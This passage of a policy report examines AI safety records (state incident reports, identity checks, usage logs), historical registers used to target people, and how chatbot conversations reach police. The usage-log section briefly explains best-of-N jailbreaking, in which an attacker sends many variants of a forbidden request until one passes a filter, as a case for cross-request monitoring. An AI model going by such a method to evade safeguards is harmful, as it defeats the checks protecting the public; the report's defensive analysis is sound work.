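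Governments can also share these reports. New York's office may pass them to any other government body at its discretion and has to consider sending them to the state attorney general. California may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The public cannot obtain them, because New York exempts them from its public-records law and the California Legislature did the same for reports under SB 53. The exemptions protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but they also prevent people from using a records request to find out whether a report mentions them. The public instead gets an anonymised annual summary from each state. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for California's first summary, and New York's begin in 2028.

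New York's law and the federal bill both exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. Lawful AI surveillance by a government would also seldom cause the deaths or property damage that the definition requires. So a government can use the reports to spot dangers in what companies do with AI, but the public would get no warning from them about the government's own use.

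### Users' identities

AI companies check identities mainly under their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, the company explained that "a small minority of developers" broke its usage policies. An identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned developer to return under another name.

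OpenAI asks for more from security researchers. Software that finds weaknesses in a network helps both its defenders and its attackers, so the company restricts these capabilities and offers them through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Biometric Update reports that individual applicants have to pass a government ID check, a know-your-customer check and a check of signals such as the health of their device. A contractor, Persona, carries out the verification. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to start using a hardware security key.

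Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses Persona. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce the company's usage policies and comply with legal obligations. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, the data can include the document's number and the user's date of birth. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) also lists a template of the user's facial geometry, which serves the same purpose as the vectors in Moscow's cameras. Persona keeps the images, Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, and both may have to disclose them under a valid legal order.

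Anthropic announced these checks, which run through Persona, in April 2026. In June many people connected them with a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 12 June an export-control directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both. Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted their passports to sort Americans from foreigners. The plan predates the directive, however. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* traces it to December 2025, when Anthropic said it would flag users who seemed to be under 18. The new privacy policy is dated 8 June, four days before the directive, and took effect on 8 July. An Anthropic engineer also denied any connection.

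A more specific rumour was that the two models had returned around 18 June with compulsory identity checks and nationality-based blocks. Tech Jack Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) could not confirm it, and both models were still suspended on 22 June.

The checks began before the directive, so it did not cause them, but that does not show how Anthropic or a government might use them later. Gizmodo points out that driving licences in most states do not show citizenship, so the checks would be a poor way to enforce such a ban. However, passports do show citizenship, and a company that already collects them could require them.

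Anthropic's accounts of who must show a document also differ slightly. A spokesperson told reporters the policy applied to a small group of users with flagged accounts and gave them a way to appeal instead of being suspended. The help page mentions "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says only that the company may ask users with consumer accounts to confirm their age or identity to keep its services safe and secure. The practice may well be as narrow as the spokesperson said, but the company could extend the checks to many more consumers without rewriting the policy. Persona's role is also a worry, because Gizmodo reports that researchers found it had compared users' biometric data with government watchlists, and that the chat platform Discord dropped a plan to work with it after the discovery.

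### Usage logs

The safety case for keeping usage logs is strongest for attacks that no single request reveals. In best-of-*N* jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *N* will work is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

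With *p* at 0.5% and *N* at 500, a filter that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it has about a 92% chance of letting at least one attempt through, even though it stops 99.5% of them. A system that can compare the 500 requests will detect that somebody is repeatedly trying the same thing.

This is one of the reasons *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives for Anthropic keeping all prompts to its strongest models, and the answers, for 30 days. The others are espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, three days before the export directive. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported at the time that the company also hoped to reduce false alarms, and that the rule could be controversial because regulated industries need to opt out of retention. Anthropic's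 *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule by November, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stores neither prompts nor answers. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. By default, nobody can read the conversations stored under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

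Many business customers still objected, and in September Anthropic offered them an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys if the customer chooses. Anthropic's software looks for patterns over time and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. More than 100 organisations, including several of the largest American banks, helped design the system. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, and the real-time filters still apply.

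OpenAI had announced a similar system on 19 August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies the same day. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software would look for patterns across a customer's requests and report to OpenAI only the type of risk and its severity. The two policies differ less than they appear to, because zero retention is an option for approved customers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models.

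Both systems weaken the claim that a company must hold readable logs to detect slow attacks. But the records still exist, and when a bank keeps them, a government with a court order can demand them from the bank. Neither system is for ordinary consumers, who cannot negotiate their contracts. Consumers who let Anthropic use their conversations to improve its models agree to let the company keep those conversations for five years.

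### A few firms and a billion users

The laws and the company policies produce records of very different sizes. Suppose New York's register lists ten private companies. Each has to name three contacts, and at most 20 owners can each hold a separate 5% of a company, so the register would contain at most about 230 current names, plus some former owners. Many would be investment funds or well-known founders. An official who wanted to pressure a company might find the list of owners useful, but would learn almost nothing from it about who in New York opposes the government.

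More than a billion people use AI. If each of them sent ten prompts a day and the companies kept everything for 30 days, the logs would hold more than 300 billion exchanges. People ask chatbots about their health, their employers and their politics, and sometimes for help with organising a protest. A language model can process one person's prompts for a few cents, so the volume of the logs would not protect them. An account also has an email address or a payment card attached, so the company can often identify the user without asking for a passport.

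The state automatically receives the register, which is a short list. Private companies hold much longer records in their logs until someone orders them to hand over part of them. Those logs would be far more valuable than the register to a government looking for critics, and no AI safety law was needed to create them.

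## How registers have been turned into target lists

Governments have several times taken a record that officials kept for an ordinary reason and used it to find people to detain or kill. This takes five steps:

1. The record names people, or at least shows where they live.
2. Somebody can link it to other records, for example through an address or an identity number.
3. The legal barrier to using it for another purpose falls, or officials ignore it.
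4. Somebody searches it for a kind of person.
5. Officials act on the result.

The people who design a register decide what it contains and how easily it links to other records. How it is used depends on whoever controls it later. The process of turning it into a target list can stop at any point if a clerk destroys a file, a judge blocks a search, or the people on the list hear about it in time.

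### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since the mid-nineteenth century for purposes such as taxation, schooling and elections. A resident's card listed their religion as well as their name, date of birth and address. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch officials already knew where almost everyone lived.

Consider the Source NY's *Netherlands during Holocaust* describes how the civil servant J.L. Lentz developed an extensive population register and an accompanying identity card. The Dutch government had decided against compulsory identity cards shortly before the invasion, but under the occupation Lentz introduced one that was very hard to forge.

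In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did so, including some 25,000 refugees from Germany and Austria. Failing to register was dangerous, because a person's municipal card might already show their religion. The Germans then excluded most of those with only one or two Jewish grandparents, which left about 140,000 people. Officials marked the remaining people's registration forms and stamped a "J" on their identity cards. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history education website, any Dutch policeman or SS guard could now easily tell whether a passer-by was Jewish. The deportations began in July 1942. The Germans deported 107,000 Jews and murdered about 102,000 of them.

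The death rate was far higher than in the neighbouring countries:

| | Jews in the country | Share killed | Who governed | Registration of Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | 140,000 | 73% | German civilian administration | Nationwide and nearly complete |
| **Belgium** | 66,000 | 40% | German army | Less systematic |
| **France** | 320,000 | 25% | German army in the north and west; a French government in the south until November 1942 | Good in Paris, uneven elsewhere |

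Antisemitism had been comparatively weak in the Netherlands, so historians have looked for other explanations, and many have pointed to the register. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, distinguished the view that registration was an essential step in the persecution from the view that it was only a useful aid. Tammes tested both by comparing registration with the share of Jews killed, first across 21 countries and areas and then across all Dutch municipalities.

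It is hard to argue that registration was essential. In Kyiv in September 1941, the Germans needed no list of names to round up the city's Jews. They put up notices ordering them to assemble, and shot more than 33,000 people in two days.

A good register also did not guarantee a high death rate. In Paris, the police built a card file from an October 1940 census of Jews. For the mass arrest of July 1942, officers received about 27,000 cards but caught only about 13,000 people, because many of the others had heard rumours or warnings and left home. In Denmark, the Germans seized the Jewish community's address lists in 1943, but word of the raid leaked, and Danes helped most of the people listed escape by sea to Sweden. The Low Countries' *sacred duty* (2019) notes that nearly all of Denmark's 8,000 Jews escaped deportation.

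Several other things set the Netherlands apart. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, from a European network of Holocaust archives, notes that the Germans left the native bureaucracies intact in all three countries, but France also continued to exist as a state. The Germans had to bargain with its government, which was readier to hand over foreign Jews than French citizens. In the Netherlands the SS and German police faced fewer constraints, and the deportations were well under way before many people could find somewhere to hide. Dutch Jews also had no unoccupied zone to flee to and no border with a neutral country.

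Differences within each country support the same conclusion. The registration rules were the same throughout the Netherlands, but survival rates varied widely between municipalities. In Belgium, the Germans deported roughly two-thirds of the Jews in Antwerp, where the police had helped with the round-ups, but well under half of those in Brussels.

The case that the register was a useful aid is much stronger. It gave officials each person's address and let them see who had failed to appear. Once people went into hiding, their last address was of little use, and the Germans turned to paid informers and bounty hunters. One such group, the Henneicke Column, arrested an estimated 8,000 to 9,000 Jews between March and October 1943, equal to about 8% of all those deported from the Netherlands. Using informers and bounty hunters was slower and more expensive, and probably accounted for only a small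 part of the total.

If the Dutch death rate had been the same as Belgium's, about 56,000 people would have died instead of 102,000. The register probably explains some of this difference, but the countries differed in too many ways for anyone to say how much. In March 1943 a Dutch resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam population register, but destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve of the people involved. Duplicates of the identity card records were also held in a building in The Hague, which British aircraft bombed in April 1944, when most of the deportations were over.

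### American census data and Japanese Americans

The 1940 US census recorded each person's race. The law prohibited the Census Bureau from releasing information that identified individuals. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in inland camps.

Congress removed the legal barrier in March 1942 with the Second War Powers Act, which allowed other agencies to obtain census data "for use in connection with the conduct of war". The provision lasted until 1947. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

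The Census Bureau helped mostly by supplying tables without names. In 2000, Seltzer and Anderson showed that it had released counts for individual city blocks, which directed officials to Japanese American neighbourhoods in California, Arizona and five other states. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, told LAist that the tables revealed nobody's identity but showed the blocks where officials were much more likely to find Japanese Americans (*Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make The Japanese American Internment Possible*).

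Suppose a city has 100,000 homes, and 1,000 of them belong to the minority that officials are looking for. If officials knock on doors at random, they will find one such family per 100 homes on average. If a table shows that all 1,000 families live on blocks with 4,000 homes in total, officials can search only those blocks and find an average of one family per four homes.

The bureau apologised in 2000 for sharing these tables but denied releasing information about individuals. Seltzer and Anderson kept looking, and HeraldNet describes how they found proof in 2007 that it had. The bureau had no record of any such release, but the chief clerk of the Commerce Department had handled requests under the war powers act. The clerk's files showed that the bureau had supplied the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. The Secret Service had asked for them in August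 1943 while investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt. Scientific American's *Confirmed* adds that the files contained copies of the Treasury's memo to the Commerce Department.

These names played no part in the removals from the West Coast, which the army had finished by then. It had not needed names for them, because it posted orders telling Japanese Americans to report. The tables helped the army plan, but local officials could probably have pointed out the same neighbourhoods. The case is better evidence of how easily a promise of confidentiality can be withdrawn. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the researchers believe the bureau broke no law. People who answered the 1940 census could not have known that Congress would change the rules two years later, and the public did not learn of the names' release for 64 years.

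The law made the names confidential again, but it did not stop the bureau from sharing statistical tables. Fordham University also mentions a 2004 report that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code.

### US tax records and immigration enforcement

Everyone who earns income in the United States has to report it, including people who live there unlawfully. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, therefore has addresses for many people whom immigration officers would like to find. The IRS long assured these people that it would not pass on their details, and community groups repeated this assurance while helping immigrants file their returns.

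Judge Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, traces the legal barrier to the Watergate scandal, which revealed that the Nixon White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". In 1976 Congress made tax information confidential, with several exceptions. One exception lets another agency obtain some information for a criminal investigation without a court order. The agency must make a written request giving the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which it is investigating, and the specific reason for the request. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information.

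The IRS had concluded from this that it could not accept a request for only an address, because the requesting agency had to supply the address itself. In 1999 it said that Congress would have to change the law before the IRS could give information to the immigration service. In 2017 it told the *Washington Post* that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

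In 2025 the Trump administration asked for the addresses anyway. Judge Talwani (2026), in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, sets out the sequence of requests:

| Date of request, 2025 | People ICE asked about | What the IRS did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | About 700,000 | Its policy did not allow the disclosure; the agencies negotiated |
| 5 June | 7,615,279 | Rejected the request after two days |
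| 24 June | About 7.3 million | Found the request deficient |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million | Accepted it and disclosed about 47,000 addresses on 7 August |

On 7 April, between the first two requests, the agencies signed an agreement on how to share addresses. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned over it. Ten days after the agreement, the IRS removed its manual's rule against address-only requests. When ICE requested data on "the full alien population" in June, it said its main aim was to "enrich the data" with the most recent addresses. ICE was asking for data fusion on over seven million people at once. The IRS staff who twice turned ICE down were applying the conditions in the new agreement, which shows that paperwork can delay a search even after an agency's leaders have approved it.

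The IRS was much less careful in its next answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses. It found 42,695 of them by matching a name and a taxpayer number, without comparing the address ICE had supplied with the one in its own files. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, which was taken as a postal code, and some entries said "Unknown Address".

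The IRS later estimated that ICE had supplied a potentially incomplete or insufficient address for fewer than 5% of these people, or at most about 2,400. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as Hussein (2026) reported in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times'*. Her figure is higher because it includes every case in which the IRS failed to check the address, even if the address was good.

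One ICE employee received all the answers. A Department of Homeland Security official told Talwani's court that comparing them with ICE's own list had produced about 33,000 updated addresses. The official also said that the data was on the computer of a "lead architect" and that nobody else had access to it at that point. If this was true and stayed true, the courts stepped in after the search but before it could lead to many arrests.

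The litigation so far has produced these rulings:

- On 21 November 2025, Kollar-Kotelly suspended the procedure and ordered the IRS to disclose addresses only in strict compliance with the law.
- On 5 February 2026, Talwani barred ICE from viewing or using the addresses it already had.
- On 24 February, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement itself. Edwards wrote that the law plainly lets the IRS disclose an address in answer to a valid request.
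- On 8 September, a different panel of the same court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

The government argued that the order hindered law enforcement. "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court", Pillard replied (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). She also warned that officials who wilfully disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences" (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The government has also appealed against Talwani's order, arguing that the law authorises the policy and that the community groups have no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The appeals court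 in Boston scheduled a hearing for 7 October 2026.

The two rulings from Washington are compatible, because ICE may lawfully obtain the address of somebody it is investigating but not a million addresses in one file. The labour that the law demands for each request therefore protects most immigrants. Software could easily complete a million forms, but under the September ruling each address may go only to an officer who is personally working on that person's case, and ICE has far too few officers for a million investigations. Congress could remove this requirement, as it removed the confidentiality of the census in 1942.

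The policy may have had effects even without arrests. One group in Talwani's case, based in New Bedford, Massachusetts, reported lower membership, attendance and income because fewer people were filing tax returns. People who fear a register try to stay out of it, which makes it less useful both for its original purpose and for finding them.

### Biometric data left in Afghanistan

A change of government can give a register to the people it was meant to catch. During the war in Afghanistan, American forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to identify insurgents and keep them out of the army and police. The government also built a payroll database, partly to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that the payroll database held about half a million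 records, each with some 40 items of information, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit.

In August 2021 the Afghan government collapsed, and the Taliban took over its offices and some of the handheld scanners American forces had used. The new rulers could then use a list of soldiers the old government had trusted to identify their former enemies, without having to change any law.

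There is less evidence that the Taliban used the biometric data than that they could have. Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that they were using the former government's employment records to find people to arrest and execute, but those are ordinary personnel files. The Taliban also learned a great deal from neighbours and informers, so it is hard to tell which victims they found only because of the records. Biometric data creates a further danger because an iris scan can identify a former soldier even after he moves to another city and takes another name.

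Old copies can also turn up for sale. In 2022 German security researchers paid $68 on eBay for a military scanner last used near Kandahar in 2012. Its unencrypted memory card still held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Wiretap systems in Athens and the United States

Sometimes outsiders break in. Many countries require telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can listen to a suspect's calls. From about August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders used this wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network to tap more than 100 mobile phones, including that of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis. Software they had planted in the company's Ericsson switches copied each call to one of 14 prepaid phones.

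Vodafone had not bought the wiretap option, but a routine upgrade from Ericsson had included the code that copies calls. The upgrade did not include the management program that would have shown Vodafone's staff which phones were being tapped, so the intruders could use the code without the staff noticing. Ericsson discovered the intruders' software only because it interfered with some text messages.

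Twenty years later, hackers entered the networks of at least nine American telecommunications companies. The US government linked the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, to China. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign spy service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI suspects.

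Storing the data with companies and requiring court orders did not protect the people affected, because the intruders bypassed the legal process. In the American case, the data was spread across several companies, but each had to maintain a system for police access, which anyone who broke in could also use to search the data.

### A register that Britain did not turn on its people

Most countries keep tax files and lists of residents, and most have never used them to round people up. Britain's wartime register resembled the Dutch one in several ways. In September 1939 the government registered more than 40 million people, issued them identity cards, and kept a central set of records. The register's stated purposes were conscription, rationing and national security.

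The register's uses did expand. Thirty-nine government agencies were using it by 1950, and police officers routinely asked motorists for their identity cards. In December of that year, a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The court upheld his conviction but declined to punish him, and the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law to make routine checks. The government abolished the cards in February 1952. The records became the basis of the National Health Service's central register, and the government kept them up to date for decades without using them to find political opponents.

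In 1940 Britain interned more than 20,000 Germans, Austrians and Italians, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis. The police knew where to find them because foreigners had to register separately with the police. That register already listed the people the government wanted to intern, whereas the general register recorded neither religion nor ethnic origin.

Courts, newspapers and elections also restrained the British government. The British case shows that a complete register can exist for a long time without anyone using it for persecution, as long as the people who control it do not want to and others can stop them. The same register could have been dangerous in other hands. If Germany had invaded, it would have given the occupiers almost everybody's address.

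### What AI safety records have in common with these registers

Most of these harms were possible because the registers named people, covered many of them, were stored centrally and were kept for a long time. AI safety records vary widely in how far they share these features.

| AI record | Whom it could identify | Coverage and storage | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer register | Contacts and large owners | A few companies, in one government office | None; officials already know whom to pressure |
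| Chip and data centre register | Mostly companies | Large sites, in one government office | Census tables, which showed where to look |
| Incident reports | A user, if the description is specific enough | Rare events, in a government office that can share them | Files on court-ordered wiretaps, which are few but sensitive |
| Cloud customer checks | Customers, with contact and payment details | From a handful of firms to every customer, held by each provider | Tax files, which supply an address for a known name |
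| Identity checks on users | Individuals, with a document and a face template | Some users, held by a contractor | Afghan biometrics |
| Usage logs | Account holders | More than a billion people, spread across companies | The Dutch register, with far more detail on each person |

The Dutch municipal card had a space for religion, and the census form had one for race. A usage log has neither, but a language model can infer a person's religion, politics or immigration status from a few months of questions. Leaving sensitive categories off a form offered some protection when clerks searched by column, but much less now that software can read the whole record and sort people by a category nobody had thought of when users typed their questions. A register can also be dangerous without any sensitive category. In the tax case, ICE already had a list of people and needed only their addresses, which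 an identity check or a payment card could also supply.

How long a company keeps records matters because persecution often begins long after they are collected. Dutch Jews registered in January 1941, and the deportations began 18 months later. The Secret Service asked for census names more than three years after the census. Over either interval, a company would have deleted logs it kept for 30 days but would still have had conversations it kept for five years. A new government could order companies to stop deleting records, but it could not recover those already destroyed, and people who heard of the order could be more careful about what they typed.

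Central storage is the feature that AI records most often lack. Several competing companies hold the usage logs, so no official can search them all with one query. A government that wants to identify its critics would have to order each company to search its logs or hand them over. A common interface for such orders would speed up answers to lawful requests, but it would also give an intruder or a later government the same access, as the wiretap systems did.

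## How reports on AI users reach the police

AI companies hold the logs of what people ask their models, so the police normally see a conversation only if the company reports it or if officials demand it. The company decides whom to report, mostly under rules it wrote itself. When officials demand a conversation, they may already have a suspect or may know only what somebody typed.

### From a flagged message to an arrest

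In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. He described the places his former girlfriend often went, and soon wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI reviewed the messages and reported him to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that federal agents passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in May. Officers visited the woman, who had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of his reaction. She had saved screenshots of his threats. Officers arrested him the same month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

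OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a user's conversations can reach the police. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and other automated tools scan what users write. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. However, CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI does not automatically refer suicidal users to the police.

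Referrals to the police are rare. OpenAI made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that is roughly one referral for every four million users. OpenAI did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures.

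There must be far more automated flags. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each week. That would be 80,000 people, and reading their conversations at ten minutes per person would take 333 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the real team as tiny and unable to keep up.

The police may also get an incomplete record. In the Florida case, they received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo describes a similar complaint in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators saw only his side of the conversation.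 The chatbot's replies could show, for example, whether a user was writing fiction or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

Anthropic has also referred users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. One concerned a user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

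### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then shot dead five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

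OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it and only banned the account. OpenAI later said it had not seen "credible and imminent planning". It also argued more generally that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced, as the law firm Edelson quotes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. That worry is reasonable, since most people who write about violence never commit any.

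After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it discovered the account only after her name became public. The journalist Mark Follman later read large parts of both accounts and found long fantasies about mass killing. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not told Follman whether its software ever flagged the second account. The company contacted the police only after the attack.

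Four federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, its head of global policy, sent them a list of commitments. At the ministers' request, OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. It would also get better at detecting banned users and regularly review the thresholds its software used. O'Leary (2026) added that OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police under its current rules. By her account, OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria several months earlier, so the shooting does not explain the whole change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

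Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia filed its own suit there in September. The company would not give the province the shooter's conversations, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The provincial attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

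Nobody can tell whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months' warning, but they might have found the evidence as weak as OpenAI's leaders did.

The federal government's main response was Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), which it introduced on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill's chatbot provisions do not require the company to notify the police, but it would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to do so, and how many notices it sent, to which forces and in what circumstances. The company would publish most of this information, but not the circumstances.

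A stronger duty could come later, because the bill would let regulations add further measures for these emergencies. GALA, an alliance of law firms, notes that the commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push AI companies to do more than the law requires. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year.

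### Warrants and subpoenas

In the United States, officials can usually get account details such as a name and payment records with a subpoena, while the conversations themselves normally require a search warrant from a judge. OpenAI (2026) says it discloses data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury. The number of government requests it receives has grown quickly:

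| Period | Account details | Conversations and other content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that officials' requests for user data rose elevenfold between the first and last periods it covers. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data for 209 of 309 requests, affecting at most 392 accounts. It refused, or had nothing to give, more often when officials asked for account details than when they asked for content. In the same six months, Anthropic received 22 requests for content or account details and provided data for nine. These numbers are small for services with so many users, although a single warrant can cover several accounts.

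The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, reports that Department of Homeland Security investigators had tried for a year to identify the administrator of a child abuse website. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify who had written the prompts. The government had arrested a suspect by the time Pfefferkorn (2025) examined the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. Pfefferkorn warned that there might be earlier warrants that were still secret.

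Most warrants for online records seek the contents of a named account. In this case, investigators already had the text of the prompts and wanted to know who had typed them, which lawyers call a reverse search. The prompts were so peculiar that few other people could have typed them. But a government could use the same method to request the names of everyone who had sought help organising a protest in a particular city. American courts might well reject such a request as too broad. In a country without independent courts, the practical limit would be whether the company could search its logs that way.

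American officials have used subpoenas to identify government critics through technology companies, though there is no public example involving a chatbot. The Department of Homeland Security can issue administrative subpoenas without asking a judge. The digital rights group EFF has compiled a list of the department's subpoenas for data on people who had criticised the government, attended protests or documented immigration enforcement. One concerned a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a government prosecutor. In another, the department asked Meta to identify the people behind six accounts that documented immigration activity in Southern California.

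The department withdrew both of these after the users went to court. It withdrew others after Reddit objected or asked questions. But Google handed over data on an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, and within two weeks PayPal gave up data on a racial justice group in Minnesota. A subpoena usually becomes public only if the company tells the user or reports it, so EFF's list leaves out an unknown number of cases, and users who do not hear of a subpoena cannot challenge it.

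A chatbot company would have more to hand over than most of these firms. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that a model is more useful to its users when it can remember more about them, but this also leaves a fuller record for the police.

### China's duty to report

Article 14 of China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to report any illegal content or illegal use they discover to the authorities. They must also stop generating the illegal content, delete it, and retrain or adjust the model. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, and keep the records. The same rules forbid content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. A provider could therefore have to report a request for a leaflet criticising the government, even if the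 user did not intend violence.

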